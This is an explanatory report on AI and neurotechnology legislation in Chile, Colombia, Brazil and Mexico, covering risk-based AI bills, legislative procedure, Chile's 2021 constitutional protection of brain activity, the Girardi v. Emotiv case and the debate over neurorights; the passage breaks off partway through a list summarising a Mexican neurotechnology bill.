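# AI and Neurotechnology Legislation in Chile, Colombia, Brazil and Mexico

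## How do these four countries make law, and what are they trying to regulate?

Since 2021 the legislatures of Chile, Colombia, Brazil and Mexico have been working on laws about artificial intelligence (AI) and neurotechnology, the devices and methods that record or alter the activity of the nervous system. Chile was the first to act on neurotechnology, with a constitutional amendment in October 2021 that protects brain activity and the information obtained from it. All four congresses have also received general AI bills, many of which closely resemble the European Union's AI Act of 2024, but none of the four countries had enacted one by the end of 2026. The term "middle-income countries" fits the group only loosely, because the World Bank classes Brazil, Colombia and Mexico as upper-middle-income and Chile as high-income, based on gross national income per person.

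### AI systems, general-purpose models and neurotechnology

An AI system is software that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. In a typical case, a company receives two thousand job applications and uses a program trained on the records of its past hires to score each applicant and pass the top fifty to a recruiter. The program learned its scoring weights from those records, along with any prejudice they contain, and nobody specified what a good candidate looks like. A spreadsheet that drops every applicant without a driving licence falls outside the definition because it applies a rule that a person wrote.

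A general-purpose model is an AI model that can do many tasks and that companies can build into many products. The model behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT drafts letters, translates, writes code and answers medical questions. Other firms pay for access to it and put it inside their own products, which may well include hiring filters. Lawyers therefore distinguish the model, the trained component, from the system, the finished product that people use. A law that assigns duties according to use is hard to apply to the model, because its developer cannot predict everything customers will do with it. Frontier models are the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. People fear that these models could cause large-scale harm by helping with cyberattacks or weapons, or by acting outside human control.

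The easiest example of neurotechnology is a consumer EEG headset. EEG (electroencephalography) uses sensors on the scalp to pick up the tiny voltages that brain cells produce when many fire together. An app turns the recording into a score for concentration or relaxation, and the manufacturer may keep the recording on its servers. Medical law covers the far more powerful neurotechnology that hospitals use, such as implanted electrodes that treat Parkinson's disease, but it may not cover a headset sold for meditation or gaming.

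Neurodata are data obtained from a person's brain or nervous system. Legal texts differ on whether the term covers only the recording or also what somebody infers from it. The difference matters because an employer or an advertiser would have more use for a concentration score than for the raw voltages behind it. Neurorights are proposed legal rights that protect the mind and brain, such as mental privacy (control over one's neurodata) and mental integrity (freedom from unwanted interference with one's brain activity). The program that turns voltages into a score will often be an AI system, so a headset that records brain activity could fall under an AI law, a data-protection law and a neurorights provision all at once.

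### The four tiers of the EU AI Act

Most of the AI bills in these countries use risk-based regulation, meaning rules that grow stricter with the harm a use of AI could cause, from no duties at all to a ban. The EU AI Act is the usual starting point. European officials commonly present it as four tiers:

- Unacceptable risk. The Act bans a short list of practices, among them social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour), subliminal manipulation and, with exceptions for the police, real-time facial recognition in public places.
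- High risk. Companies may sell and use these systems, but under strict conditions. The provider has to manage the risks, keep technical documentation, supply instructions and design the system so that a human can oversee it. The hiring filter belongs here.
- Limited risk. The main duty is openness: a chatbot has to disclose that it is a machine, and synthetic images, video and audio have to carry a mark.
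- Minimal risk. Everything else, such as a spam filter, carries no new duties.

*Brazil's AI Act*, an article-by-article comparison by the law firm Barbieri Advogados, lists the areas in the high-risk tier: education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice and critical infrastructure. In most of these areas, an error affects an individual who cannot easily opt out. The tiers apply to uses, so the same software can change tier when it is used differently. A chatbot that takes restaurant bookings has to disclose that it is a chatbot, but if it is used to rank job applicants, all the high-risk rules apply. General-purpose models have separate EU rules outside the tiers.

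Latin American drafters have kept this scheme with small changes. The Chilean bill has four risk levels, the lowest being "no evident risk", as CNN Chile reported in *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley*. In Colombia, Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos* compares the bill that lapsed in 2026 to a traffic light, with red for bans, yellow for high-risk systems and green for the rest. The chief duty for green systems would have been to tell people that AI is in use. Meanwhile, the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to 2027 and 2028, as Lozano (2026) notes in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley*. Legislators in Santiago or Brasília therefore have to judge the most demanding part of the scheme from its text, with no record yet of how it works in Europe.

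### From bill to law

All four countries are presidential republics with a two-chamber congress. An ordinary law needs a simple majority in each chamber, meaning more votes for than against among the members present. Changing the constitution is harder, and the requirements vary considerably between countries.

| Country | What a constitutional amendment requires |
|---|---|
| Chile | Four-sevenths of all sitting members in each chamber (in 2021, when Congress passed the brain-activity amendment, changes to the chapter on rights needed two-thirds) |
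| Colombia | Eight debates over two consecutive session periods, with a majority of all members in the second period |
| Brazil | Three-fifths of all members, in two rounds of voting in each chamber: 308 of 513 deputies and 49 of 81 senators |
| Mexico | Two-thirds of the members present in each chamber, then approval by a majority of the 32 local legislatures |

A constitutional provision binds later congresses, and courts can apply it directly, but it is usually short, so ordinary law supplies the definitions, duties, fines and supervising authority. Chile's 2021 amendment follows this pattern. It states the protection in a sentence or two and leaves the legislature to set the conditions for using technology on people.

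In Chile, either the president or members of Congress can introduce a bill. The constitution reserves some subjects to the president, including taxes and the creation of new public services, so a bill that sets up a regulator needs the government's support. Each chamber votes first on the bill "in general", which decides only whether to legislate on the subject, and later on each article. Between those votes, the president may file a substitute text, an amendment that replaces the whole bill but must relate directly to the original's fundamental ideas. Within that limit, the amendment can reverse the bill's policy without restarting the legislative process, so an incoming government can use its predecessor's bill to pursue its own policy.

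President José Antonio Kast's government has moved to replace the AI bill of his predecessor, Gabriel Boric. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported the plan in August, and in October Cooperativa.cl's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026) described the coming version as one without risk categories. CNN Chile reported that the Senate's science committee waited for the new text and, when it did not arrive, unanimously approved the existing bill in general in early November. The vote shows agreement that Chile should have an AI law, but very little about what that law should contain. *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026) reports that the government filed its substitute on 4 December. If the Senate adopts changes, the bill goes back to the Chamber of Deputies. If the deputies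 reject those changes, a joint committee of both chambers looks for a compromise.

Colombia regulates fundamental rights through statutory laws, which rank between the constitution and ordinary law. Congress must pass a statutory law by an absolute majority (more than half of all members, present or not) within a single legislature, and the Constitutional Court reviews it before the president signs. Colombia's general data-protection law, Law 1581 of 2012, is a statutory law, and only another statutory law can amend it, so legislators who want to add neurodata to it must follow this harder procedure. An AI bill that places duties on companies can in principle pass as an ordinary law, though this is open to dispute when the bill also regulates rights.

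Colombian bills also face a time limit. A legislature in Colombia is a working year, from 20 July to 20 June. A bill lapses if it has not had its first debate by the end of the legislature in which its sponsors filed it. If it has had that debate, it may continue into a second legislature but no further. The deadline produces a rush every June, and El Universal's *Los proyectos de ley que el Senado debe aprobar* (2026) was one of the newspaper articles counting down to it in 2026. The government's AI bill, PL 043/2025 (PL stands for *proyecto de ley*, "bill"), expired on 19 June that year without a vote. Lozano's Revista Raya article attributes this to the two-legislature limit in Law 5 of 1992, which sets Congress's rules of procedure. The dates fit the first-debate deadline better, since ministers had filed the bill only in 2025 and, by his later account, it never reached a debate. The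 bill expired even though President Gustavo Petro had attached a message of urgency, which formally obliges each chamber to decide within thirty days. Supporters of a lapsed bill have to file it again and start from the beginning.

In Brazil, a bill passed by one chamber goes to the other for revision. If the second chamber changes it, the bill returns to the first, which chooses between the versions. The Senate passed the main AI bill, PL 2338/2023, on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025. A special committee is handling it there, and the committee's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, writes the report and the text that the deputies will vote on. Because the Senate would have the last word on any changes, the deputies have good reason to agree on the text with the senators beforehand. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, cited the need for such talks as one reason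 for postponing the vote in June 2026, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Congress also attaches bills on the same subject to one another so that they move together. By 1 October 2026, PL 2338/2023 had 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

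In Brazil, only the president may propose a law that creates or reorganises bodies in the executive branch. The Senate's text of the AI bill, PL 2338/2023, put the national data-protection authority, the ANPD, in charge of coordinating a new system of AI oversight, but a senator, Rodrigo Pacheco, had introduced the bill. Lawyers call this a defect of initiative, and under Supreme Court case law the president's later signature does not repair it. To remedy this, according to the law firm Barbieri Advogados, the executive sent Congress its own bill in December 2025 to create the oversight system, for the deputies to combine with PL 2338/2023. The firm expected the matter to slip to 2027 if the Chamber did not vote before the election campaign began in August 2026. The Chamber's rules allow this because bills from the Senate are exempt when most unfinished bills are shelved at the end of a four-year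 legislature.

Mexico's difficulty comes earlier in the process, with whether the federal Congress has the power to legislate on AI. Mexico is a federation, and powers that the constitution does not grant to the federal authorities belong to the states. Article 73 lists what Congress may legislate on, and AI is not on the list by name. This matters most for a general law, a statute that binds federal, state and municipal authorities and divides tasks among them, because Congress can pass one only where the constitution allows that division. According to El Economista's *México regula la inteligencia artificial por sectores mientras aplaza la ley general* (2026), a working document published by a Senate committee in July 2025 sets out three steps: amend Articles 3 and 73 of the constitution, pass the general law, then bring 17 other legal instruments into line with it.

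On 6 August 2026 Gabriela Jiménez, a deputy of the governing party Morena, proposed a constitutional amendment that would let Congress pass laws on "the use and implementation" of AI systems, as worded in Vanguardia's *Presentan iniciativa para facultar al Congreso a legislar en materia de IA* (2026). La Verdad's *Legislaría Congreso uso de la IA* (2026) specifies that it would amend fraction XVII of Article 73. That fraction already covers information and communication technologies, so Congress could arguably pass some federal rules on AI today. In February 2026 the Morena senator Karina Isabel Ruiz Ruiz filed a bill for a national AI law with its own agency, and El Economista reported in July that it was still in committee. Congress has also legislated piecemeal in fields where its power is not in doubt, such as labour and copyright.

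### Where each country stood in December 2026

The table gives the date of each country's latest stage because the four records do not all end in the same week. The number of new bills in Colombia is uncertain. Lozano counted at least three general proposals in September and two in October. Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) places AI regulation on the agenda of the new president, Abelardo de la Espriella. In the Brazilian row, PEC means a proposed constitutional amendment.

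| Country (World Bank class) | Main AI text | Stage of the AI text | Main neurorights text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile (high-income) | Bill on AI systems, Bulletin 16821-19 | In the Senate; committee approved it in general in November 2026; government filed a substitute text on 4 December | Article 19 No. 1 of the constitution, as amended by Law 21.383 of 2021; in force |
| Colombia (upper-middle-income) | PL 043/2025, and the new bills that followed it | PL 043/2025 lapsed on 19 June 2026; new bills pending in October | Proposals in Congress |
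| Brazil (upper-middle-income) | PL 2338/2023 | Senate passed it on 10 December 2024; under discussion in the Chamber of Deputies in October 2026 | PEC 29/2023, a proposal in the Senate |
| Mexico (upper-middle-income) | Senate working document for a general law; initiative to amend Article 73 | No general law; initiative presented on 6 August 2026 | Proposals in Congress |

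## What has Chile's constitutional protection of brain activity achieved?

Chile's 2021 constitutional amendment calls for a law on the use of technology on people, but Congress has still not passed one. The best-known case associated with the amendment is Girardi v. Emotiv, decided by the Supreme Court in August 2023. The judges ordered an American company to delete one man's brain recordings and told two Chilean agencies to examine the headset that had made them. Chilean lawyers disagree about whether the amendment affected the outcome.

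### How the amendment came about

Guido Girardi, a physician and senator, began working on the idea in 2019 with Rafael Yuste, a neurobiologist at Columbia University, according to *Neuroderechos en Chile* (Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri, 2026). Yuste and the philosopher Sara Goering had led the Morningside Group, researchers who published ethical priorities for neurotechnology and AI in *Nature* in 2017. Yuste later founded the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for laws containing such protections. Chilean senators knew him from the Congreso del Futuro, a yearly science festival with close ties to the Senate.

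On 7 October 2020 Girardi and four colleagues from government and opposition parties filed a motion to amend Article 19 No. 1 of the constitution, which protects life and physical and psychological integrity. The full motion is in the Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile's *Historia de la Ley N° 21.383* (2024). One of its arguments is that a device that could steer behaviour from outside would undermine legal responsibility, because the law assumes that people act of their own free will. The senators considered this a realistic prospect. Elon Musk's company Neuralink had demonstrated a wireless brain implant in a pig that August.

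The article they proposed would have prohibited any authority or private person from using technology to increase, reduce or disturb another person's integrity without consent, and only a statute could have limited the right. The motion went to the Senate committee on science and future challenges, usually called the future committee. Yuste attended some of its sessions, as did the science minister, representatives of fifteen Chilean universities, and Ciro Colombara, a lawyer who later joined Girardi's legal team against Emotiv. According to Belisario and colleagues, legislators had trouble defining words such as "mind" and "thoughts", so the text became shorter and more cautious. The word "neurorights" does not appear in the final version.

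The amendment easily cleared the two-thirds threshold. The Senate approved it 37 to 0 in general and 39 to 0 in detail, and the Chamber of Deputies approved it in general 143 to 0, with one abstention. President Sebastián Piñera signed it on 14 October 2021, and it appeared in the official gazette as Law 21.383 on 25 October. Belisario and colleagues, who oppose the amendment, take the near-unanimity as a sign that Congress did not examine it properly. They may be right, but a text can also win this much support because it imposes no specific obligations on anyone.

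### What the amendment requires

The new paragraph states that scientific and technological development serves people and must respect life and physical and psychological integrity. It also requires the legislature to regulate the use of that development on people and to "especially safeguard brain activity, as well as the information that comes from it" (Diario Oficial, *Ley núm. 21.383*, 2021).

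The amendment is mainly an instruction to Congress. The requirements, conditions and restrictions must be set by statute, so a ministry cannot set them by decree. The amendment does not define brain activity, and it sets no deadline for Congress to act and no penalty if it doesn't. It gives individuals much less to rely on than the senators' first draft did, because it bans no particular act and does not mention consent. The phrase "information that comes from" brain activity probably covers a concentration score as well as the voltages used to calculate it, but the Supreme Court has not settled the point.

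Its position in the constitution has mattered more in practice. Article 19 No. 1 is among the rights people can defend through an *acción de protección*, an emergency action before a court of appeals against an unlawful or arbitrary act that removes, disturbs or threatens a right. The motion cited access to this action as one reason for choosing that article.

### The neuroprotection bill

A companion bill, Boletín 13.828-19, was supposed to supply the detail. As filed in 2020, it defined neural data as information obtained, directly or indirectly, from the activity of neurons. Its definition of neurotechnology was broad enough to cover established hospital treatments as well as consumer gadgets. Anyone using neurotechnology on a person would need that person's specific, informed consent. The bill would also extend Law 20.120, the 2006 statute on scientific research on human beings, to neuroscience.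 Neurotechnology devices would need authorisation from the public health institute (Instituto de Salud Pública, ISP), which registers medicines and medical devices.

The bill's most unusual provision concerned trade in neural data. When the future committee approved the bill, La Tercera's *Neurodatos* reported that it would give neural data the same status as human organs, so that nobody could traffic in them. Chileans may donate organs but not sell them. Applied literally to neural data, this rule would stop a user from selling her own recordings, even if she understood the terms and wanted the money. It would also threaten any business that offers a cheap headset in return for data.

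The Senate passed the bill, which was meant to give the amendment its content, but more than five years after it was filed it remains stalled in the Chamber of Deputies. Belisario and colleagues consider it unlikely to revive and note that the president has not renewed its urgency, the device by which a Chilean government moves a bill up the agenda.

Deputies have also invoked the constitutional mandate to support regulating children's use of the internet. In July 2026 the Chamber's science committee approved in general three bills on children's safety online, and CNN Chile's *¿Fin a la adicción a las redes sociales?* (2026) lists applying the mandate to protect minors' brain activity among their aims. In November the full Chamber passed a ban on social media for children under 14, according to BioBioChile's *Cámara da luz verde a ley que prohíbe redes sociales a menores* (2026), though it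 is unclear whether that text came from the same bills. Social media apps do not record brain signals, so legislators who invoke the amendment against them are reading "brain activity" to include anything that affects how a child's brain develops, which goes well beyond the headsets and implants in the 2020 motion. Arab's *Neuroprotección* (2026), an opinion column prompted by a case involving Meta, still calls neuroprotection the principle missing from Chile's digital policy.

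### Girardi v. Emotiv

The case began when Girardi, who had just left the Senate, bought an Insight headset online from Emotiv, a company in San Francisco. He received it at home on 21 March 2022. The Insight is a wireless headband with EEG sensors that provides data on gestures, movements, preferences, reaction times and cognitive activity. According to the Corte Suprema de Chile (2023), he opened an account in Emotiv's cloud and then installed its software, accepting the terms of use each time. Because he chose the free licence instead of the paid one, he could not export his recordings, while Emotiv kept all of them in its cloud.

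Girardi then brought an *acción de protección*. He argued that storing his brain data exposed him to re-identification, hacking, surveillance, sale of the data and reuse for purposes he had not agreed to. He relied on the constitutional guarantees of integrity, privacy, freedom of conscience and property. He also invoked Law 19.628, the 1999 data-protection statute, because Emotiv kept brain data for scientific and historical research even after a user closed the account. He asked the court to order Emotiv to rewrite its privacy policy for Chilean users, halt sales until it had done so, and delete his data.

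Emotiv answered that the Insight was a non-invasive product for self-tracking and field research and was not sold as a medical device. It said Girardi had given express consent, could have withdrawn it at any time and had never asked for deletion. It called the risks he listed hypothetical and said they applied to any online service that handles personal data. It added that its research used only anonymised recordings, and that Law 19.628 classes data that cannot be linked to a person as statistics and does not cover them.

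The Santiago Court of Appeals dismissed the action on 24 May 2023. According to *El caso Girardi con Emotiv sobre “neuroderechos”* (Pino Pino, 2025), the judges treated the dispute as one about a sale and the accompanying consent. They read the data-protection law together with the Civil Code's rules on contracts and found that Girardi had consented at every stage. They also found that the threats he alleged were abstract, whereas an *acción de protección* requires a concrete and serious threat. The court nonetheless ordered Emotiv to delete his data within fifteen days, since the company had said it was willing to do so.

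Five judges of the Supreme Court's Third Chamber reversed the decision on 9 August 2023. They first quoted the amendment in full, calling it "a direct mandate of protection", and cited several international texts on science and human rights. They then relied on a much older rule, Article 11 of Law 20.120, which requires prior, express, free and informed consent for scientific research on a human being. The judges held that Emotiv had ignored this requirement in its argument about anonymised statistics. The company needed specific consent to the research, with its purpose stated, which a customer does not give implicitly by accepting a device's terms of use.

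Because electrical brain activity used to be a private matter that only doctors dealt with, the judges considered it essential for the competent authority to examine devices like the Insight before anyone could sell them in Chile. Emotiv had marketed the headset without this assessment and without all the relevant authorisations, so the Court found breaches of Article 19 No. 1, on physical and psychological integrity, and No. 4, on privacy. It made no finding on conscience or property. It added that the headset lacked a customs certificate.

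The Court's orders were modest. It told the ISP and the customs authority to evaluate the headset and make whatever decision the law required, and it told Emotiv to delete all the data it had stored from Girardi's use of it. It did not order a new privacy policy or a halt to sales.

### What the regulators did next

Before the appeals judgment, the ISP and the Ministry of Health had told the court that the Insight needed no authorisation for sale. After the Supreme Court sent the matter back, the ISP reviewed the file again, consulted four outside experts, and again concluded that the headset is not a medical device. The customs authority replied in January 2024 that its treatment of the product depended on the ISP's classification. Bravo (2024), in an article on judicial deference to expert agencies, reports that the ISP also told the courts they had written to the wrong body if they wanted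 to apply Law 20.120, because regional health offices enforce that law.

The customs certificate was also a weak ground. It is a document for moving imported goods from customs to their destination, and it does not certify that a product is safe or legal to sell. The buyer of a device imported for personal use has to apply for the certificate, and in this case the buyer was Girardi.

The judgment only directly required Emotiv to delete one user's recordings. Bravo's account of the compliance stage covers the two agencies and records no change to the company's privacy policy. He concludes that the judgment fails because Article 11 never applied. He argues that a headset that is not a medical device cannot be an instrument of scientific research on humans. This is doubtful, because a company can do research on people with equipment that has no medical purpose, and the Court's point about consent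 concerned what Emotiv did with the recordings. Bravo's stronger objection is that the judges overrode the agencies without identifying any error in their assessment.

### What the new data-protection law adds

Much of the trouble in the case came from the age of Law 19.628, which dates from 1999 and had no dedicated authority to enforce it. Its replacement, Law 21.719, was published in December 2024, with its main provisions due to take effect on 1 December 2026. (Belisario and colleagues discuss it as a pending bill, Boletín 11.144-07.) The new law does not name neurodata, but its category of sensitive data includes health information, biometric data and a person's "human biological profile". An EEG recording linked to an identifiable user would probably fall under at least one of these. Companies generally need express consent to process sensitive data.

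In practice, Law 21.719 changes enforcement by creating a data-protection agency that can fine companies. Fines for the most serious breaches can reach 20,000 monthly tax units, about 1.4 million US dollars at late-2026 values, with higher limits for some repeat offenders. The law also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in Chile. A buyer in Girardi's position could therefore take a dispute over stored data to a specialised body instead of bringing a constitutional case.

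The law still has gaps, as a concentration or mood score may not count as health data and anonymised data are not covered. Emotiv defended its research on the grounds that the data were anonymised. Cornejo-Plaza et al. (2024) argue that data-protection rules suit neurodata badly, because neurodata do not always count as personal data and recordings stripped of names can become personal again when someone combines them with other information.

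### Are new rights needed?

The five neurorights listed in the 2020 motion came from Yuste's group. The table lists each one alongside the closest existing protection in Chilean law.

| Neuroright | The worry behind it | Nearest existing protection in Chile |
|---|---|---|
| Mental privacy | Companies or states collect and use brain data without real consent | Article 19 No. 4 (privacy and, since 2018, personal data); Law 21.719 |
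| Personal identity and autonomy | A device alters someone's memory, awareness or sense of self | Article 19 No. 1 (psychological integrity) |
| Free will and self-determination | Outside manipulation of decisions | Article 19 No. 1; Article 19 No. 6 (freedom of conscience) |
| Equal access to cognitive augmentation | Only the rich can buy better memory or attention | Only the general guarantee of equality before the law, Article 19 No. 2 |
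| Protection from algorithmic bias | Prejudice in training data carries over into devices connected to the brain | Article 19 No. 2; rules on automated decisions in Law 21.719 |

Yuste argues that the brain is different in kind from other sources of data. People cannot choose most of what an electrode picks up, as they can choose what to write in an email, and some forms of the technology can change brain activity as well as read it. He and his co-authors called in Nature for protection in international instruments and a treaty-style list of prohibited acts, like the one in the convention on enforced disappearances. There is evidence that voluntary restraint is not working. The Neurorights Foundation's *Safeguarding Brain Data* (2024) reviewed the policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies and found that 29 appeared to have access to users' neural data without meaningful limits. The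 foundation advocates new rules, but the policies it examined are public. The finding shows that consumers are poorly protected, which supports regulation of some kind but not necessarily new human rights.

In 2017, the bioethicist Marcello Ienca and the legal scholar Roberto Andorno published a narrower proposal with four rights: cognitive liberty (the freedom to use or refuse neurotechnology), mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. They argued that existing privacy law mostly protects information a person has already expressed, whereas a brain recording can capture information before the person expresses it, sometimes without her knowledge. The right to psychological continuity covers interventions that change someone's personality without causing medically recognized harm, which the right to mental integrity may not cover. Their list leaves out augmentation and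 bias, which concern fairness more than the mind.

The most common objection in Chile is that existing rights already provide this protection. Belisario and colleagues point to the constitutional guarantees in the table and to statutes on research, patients' rights and personal data. They argue that a machine that reads thoughts would be a new threat to privacy but would not create a new right, just as a new weapon does not change the content of the right to life. They also warn, drawing on López Silva and Madrid (2022), that duplicate protections could make it unclear which rule governs a case.

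The senators had anticipated this in their motion. They wrote that privacy entered modern law through an 1890 article by two American lawyers and that computers later produced a separate right to control one's personal data, so technology could create new rights again. The history is right, but one of the motion's own examples weakens the case for an amendment. In its 1983 judgment on the census, a founding text of data protection, the German Constitutional Court derived the right to control personal data from dignity and free development of the personality, both already in the constitution. New rights can therefore emerge without an amendment if courts are willing to interpret existing ones this way.

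The table also suggests that the redundancy objection is strong for mental privacy but weak for augmentation, on which Chilean law has almost no specific rules. Yet Congress dropped augmentation and bias from the amendment and kept the protection of the brain and its data, the part that overlaps most with existing law.

Vagueness is a separate problem. Pino Pino observes that Chilean legal scholarship has no settled concept of a neuroright that a judge could apply. The psychologist and philosopher Pablo López Silva objects to singling out the brain, arguing that emotions and freedom belong to a whole person, not an organ. Defenders can answer that constitutional language is usually open and that the legislature's job is to make it precise. The motion described neuroprotection as a right for Congress to develop as technology advances. But Congress has not passed the bill, which makes this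 answer less persuasive.

"Novel Neurorights: From Nonsense to Substance", a 2022 article by the German legal scholar Christoph Bublitz, makes the fullest case that neurorights devalue human rights. Bublitz argues that each new right makes it harder to insist on the others, so a proposed right should pass demanding tests, and he thinks none of Yuste's five does. He also warns, in a passage that Belisario and colleagues quote, against confusing expertise in neuroscience with expertise in regulation. Ienca and Andorno agree that new rights should be tested. They cite the philosopher James Nickel, who holds that a new human right should protect something very important, answer a common and serious threat, impose no greater burden than necessary and be feasible in most countries. Mental privacy has a reasonable claim to meet these criteria, given how many companies already store brain data. A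 right to equal augmentation is harder to defend, because little effective augmentation exists so far.

Doctors raised the objection with the most immediate consequences, which was that the neuroprotection bill could obstruct research and treatment. Ruiz and colleagues, in *Efectos negativos en la investigación y el quehacer médico en Chile* (2021), compared the bill with Law 20.584, a 2012 statute on patients' rights. That law aimed to protect patients who cannot consent, but according to the article it caused enormous and possibly irreversible damage to research on neuropsychiatric diseases. The bill risked repeating the mistake. A ban on brain–computer interfaces for people unable to consent would affect patients who cannot speak or move and who might use such an interface to communicate. Belisario and colleagues add that the bill also put at risk electroconvulsive therapy, deep brain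 stimulation and the monitoring of brain activity during anaesthesia. They also mention strokes and severe head injuries, where doctors cannot wait for signed consent. Joseph Fins, an American physician and ethicist who works on disorders of consciousness, made a similar criticism of the Chilean reform in 2022, arguing that rights framed only as protection from interference can leave brain-injured patients without help they need.

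These defects are serious, but they are in the bill, not the amendment. The amendment does not ban any treatment or require a patient's signature in an emergency. Better drafting could remove most of the bill's defects, since Article 11 of Law 20.120 already allows someone to consent to research on behalf of a person who cannot.

### Would the case have come out the same without the amendment?

Girardi v. Emotiv is a rare test of the objection that the amendment is redundant, because the amendment was in force and a court used it. Most of the outcome does not seem to depend on it. The Court of Appeals had already ordered the deletion of Girardi's data while rejecting his constitutional claim. The consent rule came from a 2006 statute, and the customs certificate was an import requirement that the ISP had introduced in 2018 for other reasons. Even the guarantees that the Supreme Court found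 were breached, integrity and privacy, predate the amendment.

Pino Pino concludes from this that the case was never about neurorights. He argues that the judges mentioned the new paragraph without interpreting it, and that a dispute over stored recordings belonged under data protection. Belisario and colleagues agree, and criticize the Court for not deciding whether brain data are personal data or, if so, sensitive data. They believe Girardi, a doctor who knew exactly what he was buying, staged the lawsuit to lend legitimacy to the pending bill.

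The amendment probably did influence the Court's demand that the health authority examine consumer headsets before sale. No statute required this, and the agencies saw no need for it. The judges justified the demand by the novelty of the technology and the state's duty to anticipate its effects, which is close to the language of the 2020 motion. The same duty let them overcome the objection that had defeated Girardi in the lower court, that the risks he alleged were hypothetical. Maite Sanz de Galdeano, a Spanish lawyer whom Bravo quotes, regards this precautionary step as the judgment's real contribution, because the Court demands more protection when less is known about the risks.

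Even so, the Third Chamber might have taken that step without the amendment. Bravo places the case in a series of decisions in which the same court used the *acción de protección* to regulate whole markets, including private health insurance and online gambling. No special constitutional clause prompted those decisions. The Court of Appeals ruled for Emotiv even with the amendment before it, so the amendment did not compel a ruling for Girardi. He would probably have had his data deleted anyway, but the amendment probably made it easier to justify the order to re-examine the headset. In response to that order, the ISP repeated its earlier view.

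## Have Brazil, Colombia and Mexico followed Chile on brain data?

None of the three countries is known to have passed a national law on neurodata. Legislators in all three have filed proposals, some of which borrow Chile's wording. Of the main proposals, only a short amendment to the constitution of one Brazilian state has become law. Some sponsors want a new constitutional right, others want data-protection law to treat neurodata as sensitive, and a Mexican senator drafted a separate law for neurotechnology.

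### Brazil

Senator Randolfe Rodrigues and 26 colleagues filed PEC 29/2023, a proposed constitutional amendment, on 13 June 2023. It would add mental integrity and algorithmic transparency (openness about how automated systems reach their results) to the fundamental rights in Article 5 of Brazil's constitution. Its single operative sentence would require scientific and technological development to ensure both, on terms set by statute. It does not define neurodata or ban any practice, so Congress would have to supply the detail later, as in Chile. In *Bill outlines protection for mental privacy in the age of neurotech*, Agência Brasil journalist Alex Rodrigues (2024) traced the idea to the Neurorights Foundation, Rafael Yuste's campaign group.

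The 27 senators who filed the proposal make up one-third of the Senate, the minimum for filing an amendment there. They came from across the political spectrum, and included members of President Lula's Workers' Party and Hamilton Mourão, vice-president under Jair Bolsonaro. The Senado Federal's official record, *Proposta de Emenda à Constituição n° 29, de 2023* (2023), shows that the proposal went to the constitution and justice committee on 26 June 2023 to await a rapporteur. Despite its cross-party support, it still had no rapporteur in August 2026. The only documents added since it reached the committee are two letters that the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers sent in October 2024. Without a rapporteur there is no committee report, so the proposal is still far from a vote.

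Some Brazilian jurists think the constitution already protects the mind implicitly, through its guarantees of dignity, privacy and liberty. On that view PEC 29/2023 would make an existing right explicit, and the more urgent task is to write an ordinary law with usable rules.

PL 522/2022, a bill by the deputy Carlos Gaguim, would amend Brazil's 2018 general data-protection law (LGPD) to define "neural data" and regulate their use. Cleber Toledo's *Projeto de Gaguim na Câmara propõe alterações na lei sobre proteção de*, a report on a regional news site, describes these data as information about the activity of the brain and other parts of the nervous system that devices such as brain–computer interfaces can capture. According to the report, the bill had got as far as being ready for the agenda of the Chamber's health committee, which is still early in the process.

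The change matters because the LGPD's closed list of sensitive data includes health, genetic and biometric data but does not mention the brain. A company may process ordinary personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's rights. It cannot use that justification for sensitive data, which require specific consent or one of a few narrower grounds. A hospital's EEG recording is plainly health data, but a score from a headset sold to improve concentration may not be. Naming neural data in the law would remove that doubt.

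Rio Grande do Sul, Brazil's southernmost state, has gone further than the federal Congress, at least formally. On 20 December 2023, its legislature adopted Amendment 85 to the state constitution, which changes Article 235. The official text from the Assembléia Legislativa do Estado do Rio Grande do Sul adds "the mental integrity of the human being" to the values on which science policy and research must be based, alongside life, health, dignity and culture. *Neurorights in Brazil*, the Neurorights Foundation's timeline of its work there, misnumbers the article as 234 and dates the federal proposal a year too early.

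The new words in the state's constitution guide policy and research, but they do not require consent, define brain data or give anyone a specific claim against a company. A headset manufacturer in Porto Alegre has the same duties to its customers as before. The foundation's description of the state as having incorporated neurorights into its constitution is therefore generous. The state could not have gone much further on data, because a federal amendment of February 2022 reserved the protection and processing of personal data to the federal legislature. Any practical effect is likely limited to research that the state funds or supervises, for example if an ethics committee cites the clause when it reviews a project.

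### Mexico

Mexican legislators have proposed amending the constitution in two ways. In August 2023, the Chamber of Deputies received a proposal to add neurorights to Article 4, which covers rights such as health. The law firm ECIJA (2024) reported in May 2024 that the proposal had not advanced. On 26 September 2023, 17 senators from several parties proposed changing Article 73 instead, to let Congress legislate on neurorights and neurotechnology. Some senators wanted a wider power that also covered AI and cybersecurity, according to MVS Noticias' *Senadores impulsan iniciativa sobre inteligencia artificial, ciberseguridad y 'neuroderechos'* (2023).

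One of the 17, Alejandra Lagunes of the Green Party, then drafted the law that the new power would have allowed. Her 200-page *Iniciativa con proyecto de decreto por el que se expide la Ley* (Lagunes Soto Ruíz, 2024) proposes a general law on neurorights and neurotechnology and would also amend statutes on health, insurance, culture and sport. She developed it over 20 working sessions, and seven of the 19 participants she names came from INAI, then the federal data-protection authority. Her preamble cites Chile's amendment and a regional model law, Parlatino's *Ley modelo de neuroderechos para América Latina y el Caribe* (2023), which lists Chilean Senate studies as a main source.

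Her bill is the most detailed of all the proposals in the three countries. Its main requirements are:

- Written consent for any use of neurotechnology on a person and any processing of neural data. Consent must be renewable, and the person responsible must keep evidence that the user understood what she agreed to.
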